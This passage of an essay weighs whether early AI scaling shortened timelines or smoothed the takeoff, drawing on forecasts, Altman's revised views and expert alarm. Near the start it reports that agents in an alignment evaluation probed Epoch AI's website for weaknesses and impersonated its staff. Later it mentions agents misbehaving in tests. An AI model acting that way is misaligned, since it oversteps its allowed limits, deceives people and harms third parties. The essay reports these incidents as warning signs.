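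The lesson didn't spread far either. In October, three months after the most widely reported AI incident of the year, agents in an outside firm's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They didn't reach any private data, but this was the same kind of failure, in a test meant to improve safety.

None of this shows how close superintelligence is. Altman said in July that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had already arrived, but an expert quoted in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said the Hugging Face breach didn't prove it.

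### How far did the forecasts move?

If early scaling brought transformative AI closer, forecasts should have moved earlier. Cotra's 2020 report put the median date at about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

| Who | Event | When they forecast it | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines outperform people at every task | 2022 | About 2060 |
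| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | The same | 2023 | 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasters | Superintelligence | Before the 2023 revision | 2043 |
| Metaculus forecasters | Superintelligence | Early 2023 | 2031 |
| Metaculus forecasters | First general AI system | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Spring 2026 | 2050 |
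| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | August 2026 | End of 2028 |

(The panel's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition is demanding, requiring AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.)

The large shifts in forecasts came in 2022 and 2023, and they overstate how much early scaling shortened timelines. A forecast can move because events have brought the date forward or because forecasters have learned something about a date that hasn't changed. Even Habryka's estimate of ChatGPT's effect on timelines, at most 16 weeks, is less than 3 percent of the 12 years by which the Metaculus date moved. The two years that Davidson attributed to faster growth in spending would be a sixth.

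Forecasters mostly learned that they had been wrong, as Christiano had hoped, but they were still underestimating AI in 2026. According to thezvi, the METR team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

After METR published its findings on 5 November, forecasts moved again. Kokotajlo said that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, seemed likely in 2027 "after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that superintelligence able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but worries that some people now treat it as the expected case.

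### Altman changes his mind about the takeoff

In 2023, when he published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman claimed that short timelines would come with a slow takeoff. He has since become less sure that takeoff will be slow, saying in a Reddit Q&A in early 2025 that a fast takeoff was "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago", as quoted in Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*.

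Altman was more definite in February 2026, when he said in an interview at the Indian event Express Adda that it would be "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found "stressful and anxiety-inducing". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* places the remark about 39 minutes into the recording and reports that he also said OpenAI's internal models were already speeding up its research. At a summit that month, he predicted early forms of superintelligence within a few years, according to The Core.

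He has also changed his mind about the economy, but in the opposite direction. After OpenAI reported modest revenue growth for the second quarter of 2026, he admitted he had expected AI to disrupt businesses much faster. He blamed how hard it is for companies and individuals to change their habits, according to CTech's *Sam Altman admits he underestimated how slowly the economy would embrace AI*.

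Altman now thinks AI is improving faster, and people are adapting more slowly, than he had assumed. Both revisions count against the 2023 plan. In December 2025 he said he worried about the rate of change and could imagine "us getting that wrong" (Fortune, 2025).

An advocate of the trade can reply that Altman changed his mind about the technology but not about the effect of scaling. If AI turns out to be very good at improving AI, the takeoff will be faster than he expected no matter when companies started scaling, but it might have been even faster if they had started later with more hardware in reserve.

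### The world in which nobody scaled early

Nobody can observe what would have happened if companies had waited, so evidence from these six years supports or weakens the case for early scaling only if it would have been different in that scenario. The table lists what each side might have expected to see by late 2026.

| If the bet was paying off | If it wasn't | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| General capability rises without large jumps | New methods cause sudden gains | Mostly steady, with one step in 2024 and abrupt gains on some tests |
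| Growth slows as developers use up the overhang | Growth continues or speeds up | It sped up |
| Experts see each stage coming | Events keep overtaking forecasts | Events overtook forecasts several times |
| Failures appear while they are still minor | The first serious failure is a disaster | Failures appeared and people contained them |
| Safety work grows as risks become visible | Companies put the effort into capabilities | It grew, mostly in 2026 |
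| Rules and coordination arrive in time | The takeoff starts without them | A few laws and voluntary agreements, with no agreed limit on speed |

Some of these signs are weak evidence about whether the trade worked. Capable agents would probably have misbehaved in tests and alarmed people whenever anyone built them. Suppose such warnings were 90 percent likely if early scaling was making the takeoff more gradual and 75 percent likely if it wasn't. Seeing them would raise the probability that it was from 50 percent to only about 55 percent. Also seeing repeated surprises among forecasters would lower it to about 38 percent, if those were 30 percent likely in the first case and 60 percent likely in the second. These probabilities are invented, and a defender of early scaling would choose different ones, but the same test applies to any sign in the table.

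Chinese developers come closest to being a group that scaled later, since they have had fewer advanced chips than American developers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, matched the leading American models from about four or five months earlier. This suggests that starting behind doesn't delay developers much, but the comparison isn't a fair test of what would happen if everyone waited, because Chinese companies could learn from the American models ahead of them.

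People who disagreed in 2023 now hold very similar views about the present. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he said in November that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. According to thezvi, Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Thezvi thinks that nobody has a plan likely to make superintelligence go well if it arrives in 2027, and that people need more time.

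Christiano already thought in 2023 that faster progress was probably harmful, so his view isn't a reversal. But reducing the overhang was supposed to leave enough time to make use of in the months close to dangerous systems, and he no longer expects there to be enough.

Others think the alarm is premature. Mother Jones notes that predictions of catastrophe by next May are outliers even among people who worry about extinction. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion said that METR's report on Anthropic left out too much, and Cotra, who finds the report alarming, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. If the sceptics are right, the takeoff hasn't really started, and the companies could still use the time that early scaling was meant to provide.
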